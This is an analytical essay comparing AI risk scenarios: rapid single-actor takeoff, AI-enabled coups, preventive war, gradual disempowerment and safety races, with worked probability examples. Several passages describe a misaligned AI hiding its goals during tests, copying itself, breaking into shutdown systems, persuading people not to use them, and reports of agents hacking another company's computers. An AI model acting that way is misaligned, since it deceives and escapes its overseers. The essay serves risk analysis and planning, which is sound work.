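A rapid takeoff that leaves one actor far ahead could go wrong in at least three ways. People could lose control of the AI that gave the actor its lead. A few people could keep control of it and use it to take over one or more states. Or a rival that feared domination could attack while it still had the chance. Dominance need not be catastrophic, though, since the actor might share the benefits and leave other countries alone.

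Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. Arms races have always carried the risks of defeat and war, but in this one both sides could be defeated by the AI they are building. The paper gives less space to a takeover from within the country, though that danger may well come first.

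### A system that nobody can correct

Loss of control would begin in training. Developers reward an AI system for what it does without being able to see why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, so a system may finish training with goals its developers never intended. For this to end in disaster, the system must behave well enough in tests that the developers keep using it. They must then let it do AI research until it, or its successors, can outwit the people checking it. Finally, it must gain power that people can't take back, for example by copying itself onto other computers, breaking into the systems meant to shut it down, or talking people out of using them. None of this requires consciousness or hatred of people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that has more resources and can't be shut down.

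Concealment seems to be the weakest part of this scenario, because a system has to hide its goals while it is still prone to mistakes. Rendall and colleagues note that the leading systems can often tell a test from real use, and sometimes behave differently. But developers do catch them. OpenAI's agents, for instance, left plenty of evidence when they broke into another company's computers in July 2026. Such harmful but survivable incidents, often called warning shots, give people a chance to fix the problem before a system is capable enough to succeed.

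A rapid takeoff leaves fewer chances to fix a flawed model. Suppose two years of progress at the old pace separate the first system that tries to escape control from the first that would succeed, and developers need six weeks to notice a problem, find its cause and retrain the model. At the old pace, they have time for 17 rounds of repair. If progress is ten times as fast, they have about ten weeks, enough for one round. AI could speed up the repairs too, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the result. If half of the six weeks is human work that takes as long as before and the rest goes ten times as fast, developers get three rounds.

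A single actor also has to get everything right by itself. If its model has a flaw, every copy has it, and nobody else has a system of similar ability that could check the model's work or help contain it. If there were a close competitor, its system might be able to do this, unless both companies had trained their models in much the same way and ended up with the same flaw.

Suspicion could make a rapid takeoff more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will soon be too strong to stop, and the AI predicts that they will try to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to move first, even if both would rather cooperate. A developer with only two weeks may not dare to investigate before doing something drastic, as one with years could.

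Nobody can put a reliable number on any of this. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, cites another result from that survey, in which just over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. These are opinions, and three years old, but they show that the worry is not confined to a fringe.

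### A small group with obedient AI

If alignment works and the AI does exactly what its owners want, the danger comes from the owners. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would end rulers' dependence on other people, which is one of the oldest protections against tyranny. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the troops they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI had been doing the soldiers' work, it might have carried out the attack.

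For such a plot to succeed, a small group has to control AI that is good enough to replace these people or defeat them. The AI has to obey the group even when its orders are illegal, and the group has to finish before others can stop it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly fill the army and civil service with AI loyal only to them. A company's boss, or perhaps a single engineer, could plant a secret loyalty in AI systems that the army buys in the belief that they will obey the law, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help to build. Or a group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

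A rapid single-actor takeoff makes exclusive access much more valuable. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, that model may be ahead of the ones judges, journalists and legislators use by as much progress as once took years. The law also falls behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. And if there is only one leading actor, no rival company has AI good enough to expose a plot to seize power, and no foreign country is strong enough to help the people resisting it.

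Physical force would be the hardest thing for a plotter to obtain. When a takeoff of a few months begins, nearly all soldiers and police are still human, and armies take years to buy new equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a frontier company might build an automated army from scratch very rapidly, but this assumes that robots and factories are already multiplying, which would probably happen after the explosion in software. Until then, the company's boss would have to rely on hacking, persuasion or blackmail. A president would be much better placed, because the army already takes the president's orders and AI would have to replace only the people who would refuse an illegal one.

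A group that succeeded would be hard to remove. It could use AI to watch everybody and keep its AI workers loyal by regularly replacing them with fresh copies of a version it trusted. It would also control later, more capable AI, so nobody else could use that AI to remove the group.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI before AI can seize power alone, since it is easier with the help of willing humans who already have some power. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* added that a human coup would make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power itself. The same reader observed that if the AI handed power to the plotters as instructed, this would at least be evidence that alignment works.

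### Rivals who decide not to wait

States sometimes attack because they expect to be weaker later. Before attacking the leader in AI, a rival would have to notice or expect a takeoff. It would have to conclude that the leader would gain a lasting advantage and use it to "trample" its adversaries, the fear that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) aims to reduce. It would also have to believe that an attack could prevent this outcome, and that the consequences of attacking, possibly including nuclear war, would be less bad than those of waiting.

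In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways a preventive war might start and judged its probability low in absolute terms. According to passages quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage. Rivals are more likely to think they can catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces.

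A rival's case for attacking is most likely to fail because the attack might not work or might have unacceptable consequences. Cyberattacks might only delay a large AI programme. Bombing data centres might do more, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over what looks like harmless research. Many politicians also regard superintelligence as science fiction, so they are slow both to prepare for it and to fight over it.

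A rapid takeoff by one actor could lead to war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and governments would find it hard to dismiss clear signs of a rival's intelligence explosion as fiction. They can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for such a crisis to begin.

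A rapid takeoff would give leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Having one leader gives rivals a single target and a strong reason to hit it. If several countries were roughly level, destroying one country's programme would mostly help the others. The RAND analysis recommends making data centres harder to destroy and spreading them out, so that a few strikes couldn't end a programme. (Some strategists would rather have governments threaten sabotage as a deterrent, an idea that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls compelling but rejects.)

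The risk that a rival attacks an AI project depends more on how fast the rival expects a takeoff to be than on how fast it would actually be. A rapid takeoff in secret might be over before any rival noticed it, while a rival that wrongly expected one might attack a project that would never have become dominant. Some risk of attack therefore exists even if a rapid takeoff is impossible.

The leader could also be the one to attack. Burdette and Demelash think a state is relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that the leader would already know what AGI can do and could use it to plan the attack, whereas a rival would have to act on a forecast.

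Missile defence would add to the temptation to strike first. A state with an effective shield could launch a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation, and other states might strike before it was finished. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such a shield and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Even if he is right, governments that feared a first strike could still be quick to fire in a crisis.

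### Which dangers need both conditions

A rapid takeoff with several actors would keep some of these dangers, and so would a slow one with a single winner.

The risk of sudden loss of control depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff. Several companies going through an intelligence explosion together would have as little time for repairs as a single company would, and competition would tempt them to skip some. A slow takeoff that ended with one winner would allow many more rounds of repairs.

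The risk of a takeover by a small group depends more on the number of actors than on the speed of takeoff. A slow takeoff might make a takeover easier, since ten years is long enough to automate an army. Rival companies are some protection against an ambitious chief executive, but not against a president who controls them all. Rival countries might keep the new regime from spreading, but they couldn't prevent the coup. So the number of independent actors within each country matters most.

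A country would attack preventively only if it expected a rival to dominate. It could expect this in a slow takeoff too, and ordinary shifts in power have led to war before, but governments would have years to negotiate. If several countries were nearly level in a rapid takeoff, each would have less to gain from attacking another, though any of them might fear that a small gap was about to widen.

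### The case for a single leading project

Some people think a rapid takeoff would be safest with one project far ahead of its rivals, because that project would have time to be careful. A safe system generally costs more to build than an unsafe one of equal ability, a difference known as the alignment tax, and developers who skip the extra safety work can overtake those who do it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and, if necessary, "cash in" part of it on extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list a strong lead as one way to slow an explosion down. A leader could pause without being overtaken, and if it was far enough ahead, the race would be over and nobody would have a reason to skimp on safety to win it.

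Having fewer projects also means fewer chances of a fatal mistake. If each project has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 5 percent with one project, 23 percent with five and 40 percent with ten. This favours a single project only if one failure dooms everybody. If the other projects could contain a rogue system, it might be safer to have several. The argument for a single project is strongest in a rapid takeoff, where containment is least likely because the first system to go wrong could be far ahead within weeks.

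But the leader needs enough time to use its advantage, and it can pause only until its rival catches up. In the earlier example of two companies three months apart, a tenfold acceleration left the leader 18 days if 30 percent of its progress stayed secret. AI researchers working at ten times human speed might do six months of safety research in that time. The repair described earlier would take slightly too long, because it needs three weeks of human work.

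Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on many things going right. China must refrain from attacking while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage the United States can bear. The US government must also want to use its lead to improve safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, so an American sprint might prompt it to start.

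The leader could also abuse its position. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging Western efforts into one. It finds the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively guesses that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. Merging might not improve security either. The essay notes that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them with, but might provoke larger and earlier attacks. *AI centralization and the One Ring* is deliberately one-sided in warning against centralization, but it concedes that many separate projects may find it harder to coordinate on safety standards.

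A monopoly can also make honest mistakes, and no competitor would be doing things differently to expose them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively concludes that a joint project between countries is the most desirable feasible arrangement, but lists bureaucracy and worse decisions as possible drawbacks, as well as concentrated power.

Even a competent, well-meaning project would be making decisions for billions of people who had no say in it. Private American companies currently lead AGI development, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, a coalition of democratic countries should run it. The arrangement would be temporary, and outsiders would receive major benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe.

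The argument for a single project is that a monopoly would give it time to be careful. Several leading projects could also gain that time by agreeing to pause together, if they could trust one another to keep the agreement.

### High stakes and early deadlines

Human extinction is permanent, and a dictatorship with a perfectly loyal AI workforce might be nearly so, which is a reason to give this scenario extra weight. If the stakes are equal, the rapid single-actor case deserves the next unit of work when its probability is above about 9 percent. If twice as much is at stake as in the alternative, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. The narrow version, in which a company or AI system dominates by itself, exceeds that threshold at its estimated 8 percent. But if early work is futile in four out of five rapid takeoffs, doubling the stakes lowers the threshold only from 33 percent to 20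 percent, and even the full scenario, at about 17 percent, falls slightly short.

Many protective measures take longer than the takeoff. Political terms last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months. If a treaty needs three years of negotiation and the takeoff lasts nine months, diplomats have to start more than two years before the takeoff to finish by its end. If AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and a takeoff follows at once, it is already too late to start negotiating such a treaty.

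Other opportunities disappear once it becomes clear who is winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that as long as nobody knows whether the United States or China will win, each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. A country that has already won has no such reason to share. Similarly, AI researchers can refuse to work for a reckless company only while the company still needs them.

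Preventing a takeover by a small group is probably the most urgent task. People could attempt one with AI that is still too weak to take over by itself, and they will resist restraint harder as their chances improve. Right now, nearly everyone in a democracy, including most of the people who might one day be able to seize the government, would agree that no small group should have that power.

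## What could go wrong in slow multi-actor change

In a slow takeoff with many actors, people could lose control without anybody seizing it. Companies would replace their staff one department at a time, governments would let AI draft more of their laws, and each decision would look reasonable to whoever made it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*, defining it as a loss of human influence from steady improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or a plot by AI systems.

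Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people can deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, but more because these institutions can't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Every modern society has had this dependence, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people.

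### How institutions stop needing people

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has been about 60 percent of national income for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. Earlier machines took over particular jobs, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AGI would leave them few jobs to move to. As their share of income fell, they would have less influence over what companies produce.

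Companies would have strong reasons to hand work and decisions over to AI. A firm that waits for a human to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such rules apply to AI. Young people may stop training for work they expect to disappear, which would leave employers even more dependent on machines. Wages may not give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economists, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

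Governments could lose their dependence on people too. Some oil-rich states hardly tax their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Autocratic South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed educated workers, so they invested in schools, which helped them become democracies within two generations. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be more like an oil state. It might also replace police and soldiers with AI, just to save money or keep up with a rival's army, and coups would then be easier because there would be fewer people who could refuse to take part.

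The argument about culture is harder to state precisely. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and pass on most of what people read, harmful ideas could survive without human believers. Patterns of behaviour can already pass from one AI system to another through the public internet. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that did little harm. Users wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

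Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

If companies stop serving people, governments can tax the companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protects citizens from manipulative AI media gains power over what they know. Giving voters more direct power makes the government more vulnerable to anyone who manipulates them. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

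This shows that each remedy has drawbacks, but some may still work. Pensioners already live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a country with strong institutions may stay responsive to its citizens even if it stops depending on their taxes. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and no country has yet tried to do without both.

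### Firms that trade mainly with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how humans might lose control of industry. In his scenario, competing software companies sell an AI assistant that manages staff better than human managers do, and firms that don't buy it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing find it quickest to deal with one another. Together these companies, which Critch calls a "production web", can soon make everything they need. Their human employees retire with generous packages, and shops fill with cheap goods.

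Regulators can't keep track of what the companies are doing. Competition law doesn't help, because it mostly applies when consumers are getting a bad deal, and these consumers are getting a very good one. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they rely on those companies for food and electricity, and in one version of the scenario a shutdown would mean civil war. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

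Some arithmetic shows why nobody might object in time. Suppose automated firms sell 100 units a year to people and 5 units to one another, for use in their own expansion. Sales to people grow by 3 percent a year, while trade among the firms doubles every year:

| Year | Sales to people | Sales among the firms | People's share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 3 | 109 | 40 | 73% |
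| 5 | 116 | 160 | 42% |
| 8 | 127 | 1,280 | 9% |
| 10 | 134 | 5,120 | 3% |

People buy more every year, and after ten years they buy a third more than at the start. But a complete boycott would then cost the firms only 3 percent of their sales, down from 95 percent originally. If trade among the firms doubles only every three years, people still account for 73 percent of sales after ten years, but only about 5 percent after thirty.

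Trade between firms can benefit households. A steel mill sells almost nothing directly to them, but its steel ends up in their cars and kitchens. In Critch's story, the firms increasingly mine metal to build robots that mine more metal, and people get less and less of the output.

Critch thinks competition would produce this outcome almost regardless of who does what. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, AI might replace managers before engineers or engineers before managers. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones until they relax their own. All the versions end in the same way, so Critch argues that making particular AI systems safe isn't enough, and that people must also reduce the competitive pressure. (Several stories by one author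 with the same ending are not much evidence, of course. Critch also tells a fast version, in which the whole process takes little more than a year.)

An obvious objection is that companies have owners, and if a company's AI does what its owners want, they can tell it to leave the farmland alone. The production web can escape control only if the owners lose power over their companies or are unwilling to use that power.

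### Whether honest AI would be enough

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had already described how owners could lose control. Training by trial and error makes AI good at whatever people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country. A police department's AI may reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, and a company's AI may raise profits by manipulating customers.

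At first, people notice when their measures fail and choose better ones. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to check them, and they have to train that AI on something measurable too. Investors eventually own shares in enormously profitable companies but are "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact." There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

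In Christiano's scenario, alignment has failed, so the AI advisers don't warn their clients. An AI that really tried to help its user would presumably answer honestly if the user asked, "Am I losing control of my company?" That would remove much of the danger Christiano describes and some of the danger in Critch's story.

Honest AI advisers might not stop gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. Suppose an honest adviser tells the head of a shipping company that replacing the last human dispatchers will make people a little more powerless, but that the company will go bankrupt if it alone keeps them. Both statements are true, so the company replaces the dispatchers to survive. The warning helps only if the company's competitors can agree to act on it too. Honest advisers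 could make such agreements easier to negotiate, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with events.

Competition could also shift power between owners whose AI obeys them perfectly. Suppose two people own equally large automated businesses that earn 20 percent a year. One spends half the income on family and neighbours, while the other reinvests everything. After 30 years, the generous owner is 17 times as rich as before but has only 7 percent of their combined wealth. The other owner controls the other 93 percent without having cheated. People who start with nothing would have even less influence, and AI that faithfully serves its owners would not change that.

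Most people could therefore lose their influence even if all AI is aligned with its users. It is harder to see how everyone, including owners, generals and presidents, could lose it unless AI is misaligned or has misled them. Otherwise, somebody could still give the order to stop.

### Accidents that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Climate change builds up in a similar way, since no single car journey does noticeable harm.

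Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Forged videos and personalized propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Hackers use AI to turn household gadgets into networks that attack power grids. People censor themselves because someone may be watching. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it much less able to cope with the next shock.

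Kasirzadeh expects this path to end in collapse, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave a society that runs smoothly but in which people don't matter. Christiano's account allows for both. In its second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well only as long as people could recover from a revolt. Once people depend on automation too heavily to recover, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures in which these systems stop obeying, and the decades-long decline might end within days.

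Interactions between AI systems are one source of smaller disruptions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways such interactions can fail. In miscoordination, the systems share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In conflict, which need not involve fighting, they have different goals and reach a result that is worse for everyone than it needed to be. In collusion, they cooperate when people want them to compete.

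Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Although each had learned its own rule well, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

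One risk is conflict between AI systems. In an experiment where 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a lake full of fish, even the most advanced models avoided ruining the resource only 54 percent of the time. A milder example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This works well for the user, but if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table.

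These experiments used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Better communication should reduce miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues expect, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as AI becomes more capable, because these failures come from the systems' goals. Two countries with perfectly loyal AI generals can still go to war with each other. But AI could also help countries find compromises and check that both sides keep to them, which people have often done badly.

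### Whether people would fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), doubts that people would put up with any of this quietly. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that make them better. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and screenwriters have demanded rules on how studios use AI. The workers whose jobs are now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing.

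Jedlička expects turning points and conflict instead of a smooth decline. People who make their living from AI could form one political bloc, and people who have lost their work or independence could form another. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's ruling party can control how companies use AI. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of transformative AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. People frightened by a forecast of disempowerment could then act to prevent it.

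Jedlička is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth. But resistance often fails, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. Later workers won better conditions partly because factories couldn't run during a strike. AI would remove that advantage, so resistance has a much better chance while employers still need people. Jedlička also concedes that the decline could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that suppressed it could end up stronger.

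National differences help only if a country can stay different while competing with others. Christiano expects countries that limit AI to fall behind economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues also expect them to fall behind economically. How far behind matters, because countries already give up some output for long holidays and clean rivers without being conquered, and they might give up some more to keep people in charge. They could hardly do so if their rivals' economies were doubling every year.

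In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments will overlook slow problems because they will be too busy with visible crises. AI systems that select news to hold people's attention favour dramatic events, and politicians respond by moving money and skilled analysts from prevention to emergencies. Eventually the government has few people left who could foresee a slow problem, so it hands more decisions to AI. The AI then keeps applying the values its designers gave it, even after the public's values have changed.

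In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as formal ways to challenge AI decisions. Sahoo concludes that the safeguards delay this loss but don't prevent it. Even so, an extra 10 to 15 years would be very useful for finding a better solution. The simulation shows how the loss could happen, but its dates deserve little weight because they come from equations about governments that don't exist yet.

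Sahoo's argument also makes Jedlička's less reassuring. Public anger about layoffs could dominate politics for years while hardly anyone asks who controls the police drones. A government might then satisfy the protesters with generous payments, which would make them more dependent on it.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence global and permanent. They argue that even terrible regimes in the past depended on people and eventually broke down if they couldn't meet basic human needs. An economy run by AI could continue indefinitely without meeting those needs.

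The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is the least convincing part of the argument. For much of the decline, people would still have votes, property and the legal right to switch machines off. Relearning how to run a power grid might take decades, but that would not make the loss permanent. It becomes permanent only if people can no longer take back control anywhere in the world. For that to happen, either AI systems would have to ignore the order to hand it over, or the few people who could give that order would have to refuse.

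Christiano imagines the first possibility as military leaders issuing a command one day and finding that nobody carries it out. The second is close to a coup, except that the group in charge would already have most of the power it needed. So gradual disempowerment may be most dangerous because it would make a later takeover easy. An AI system that must defeat a human army and a working government has a much harder task than one that already runs both. Some work aimed at sudden takeovers, such as testing whether AI systems secretly seek power, would therefore help in the slow scenario too.

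### The advantages of many powers

Some people want a world with many powers despite these dangers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, by a writer at the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralized technology, argues that planners have examined the risks of such a world more closely than those of a single dominant project. It says a single organization in charge of advanced AI would invite abuse and preventive attack, and would attract ruthless people who wanted to run it. One accident or theft could also be catastrophic. With many developers, more people would be looking for flaws in AI systems, and a deceptive AI would have a harder time fooling them.

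The same essay concedes that many actors might gain access to biological weapons and powerful hacking tools, that some would keep trying to take over, and that competition could trap everyone in choices nobody wanted. It doesn't claim that having many powers is clearly better, only that the possibility deserves more attention, which seems fair.

However, having many actors doesn't guarantee variety. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, warns that AI agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and that their shared mistake looks like agreement to a human supervisor. Suppose five AI systems check a design, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. All five would miss it once in 100,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in 10 if the systems were effectively copies. Hundreds of AI companies that rely on three or four underlying models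 would therefore provide much less protection than their number suggests.

Rival powers can also check one another without benefiting ordinary people. European kings fought for centuries to stop any one of them from dominating the continent, but most of their subjects never had a vote. Competition between AI companies or AI-run states could similarly prevent a single winner while pushing all of them to stop relying on people. Rivalry can protect people from gradual disempowerment only if some of the rivals answer to them.

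### High stakes that are easy to ignore

Gradual disempowerment could end in extinction. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance, on top of the risk from other causes, that people would slowly cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of the danger in the 2030s. That estimate is extreme, and such an outcome requires governments and owners to remain helpless while the air and water run out. Relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, seems more likely because fewer things have to go wrong.

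How bad that would be depends on what one values. Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive today might accept it, since it could bring better medicine, more money and less work. Someone who cares mainly about what humanity could achieve over thousands of years might consider it nearly as bad as extinction, because people would control only a tiny part of the future's resources. The stakes are therefore probably lower in the slow scenario than in the rapid one, but forecasting can't settle how much lower.

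The earlier worked example assumed 10 units of useful work on the rapid case and 100 on the slow one. The estimated probabilities are now 17 percent for the rapid single-actor scenario and 53 percent for the slow multi-actor one. With equal stakes, an extra unit of work is still worth more in the rapid case, at 0.17/10 = 0.017 compared with 0.53/100 = 0.0053 in the slow one. The two would be equal if the slow case got only 31 units of useful work, or 16 units if it also had half as much at stake.

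A shortfall of that size is quite possible. A slow takeoff gives people years to notice and correct mistakes, and a rogue AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers will get the attention it needs. But gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident like that. In the example of the automated firms, people buy more every year while losing their power to influence the firms. A slow takeoff may last for decades, but workers, customers and voters could lose the ability to force a change much sooner.

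## When rivals have reason to hold back

Workers and voters may lose the power to slow AI down, but the developers could still do it, and some of their leaders say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard.

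A careful company bears the losses from its own delays, but it still suffers if a rival releases something dangerous in the meantime. So companies that would all prefer a safe race can end up in a dangerous one, even if nobody running them is reckless or dishonest.

### A race between two teams

The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

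score = ability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

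The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the least able team can catch up with the most able one by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap.

Two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and the AI always works, so each can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54. The careful team's expected payoff drops to 0.41, so it has a reason to cut its own precautions too.

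Both teams stop cutting safety when they reach a level of 0.5. If one team went down to 0.4, it would again have a 59.5 percent chance of winning, but its expected value would fall from 0.25 to 0.238 (0.595 × 0.4). If it went back up to 0.6 alone, its expected value would be 0.243. Each team now expects half of what it did at the start, and the world has a 50 percent chance of disaster.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. If each team knows its own ability x but not the others', it instead chooses x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all abilities are public, the best team wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e.

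For example, suppose the abilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and e is 0.5. The leader's safety level is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weaker team could still win by dropping its own safety just below 0.3, but its AI would then work only 30 percent of the time. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the weaker team (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it has no reason to lower its safety. If the teams were completely hostile, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead.

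The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

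More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team in a field of five probably won't win, so it loses little by planning to cut corners. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

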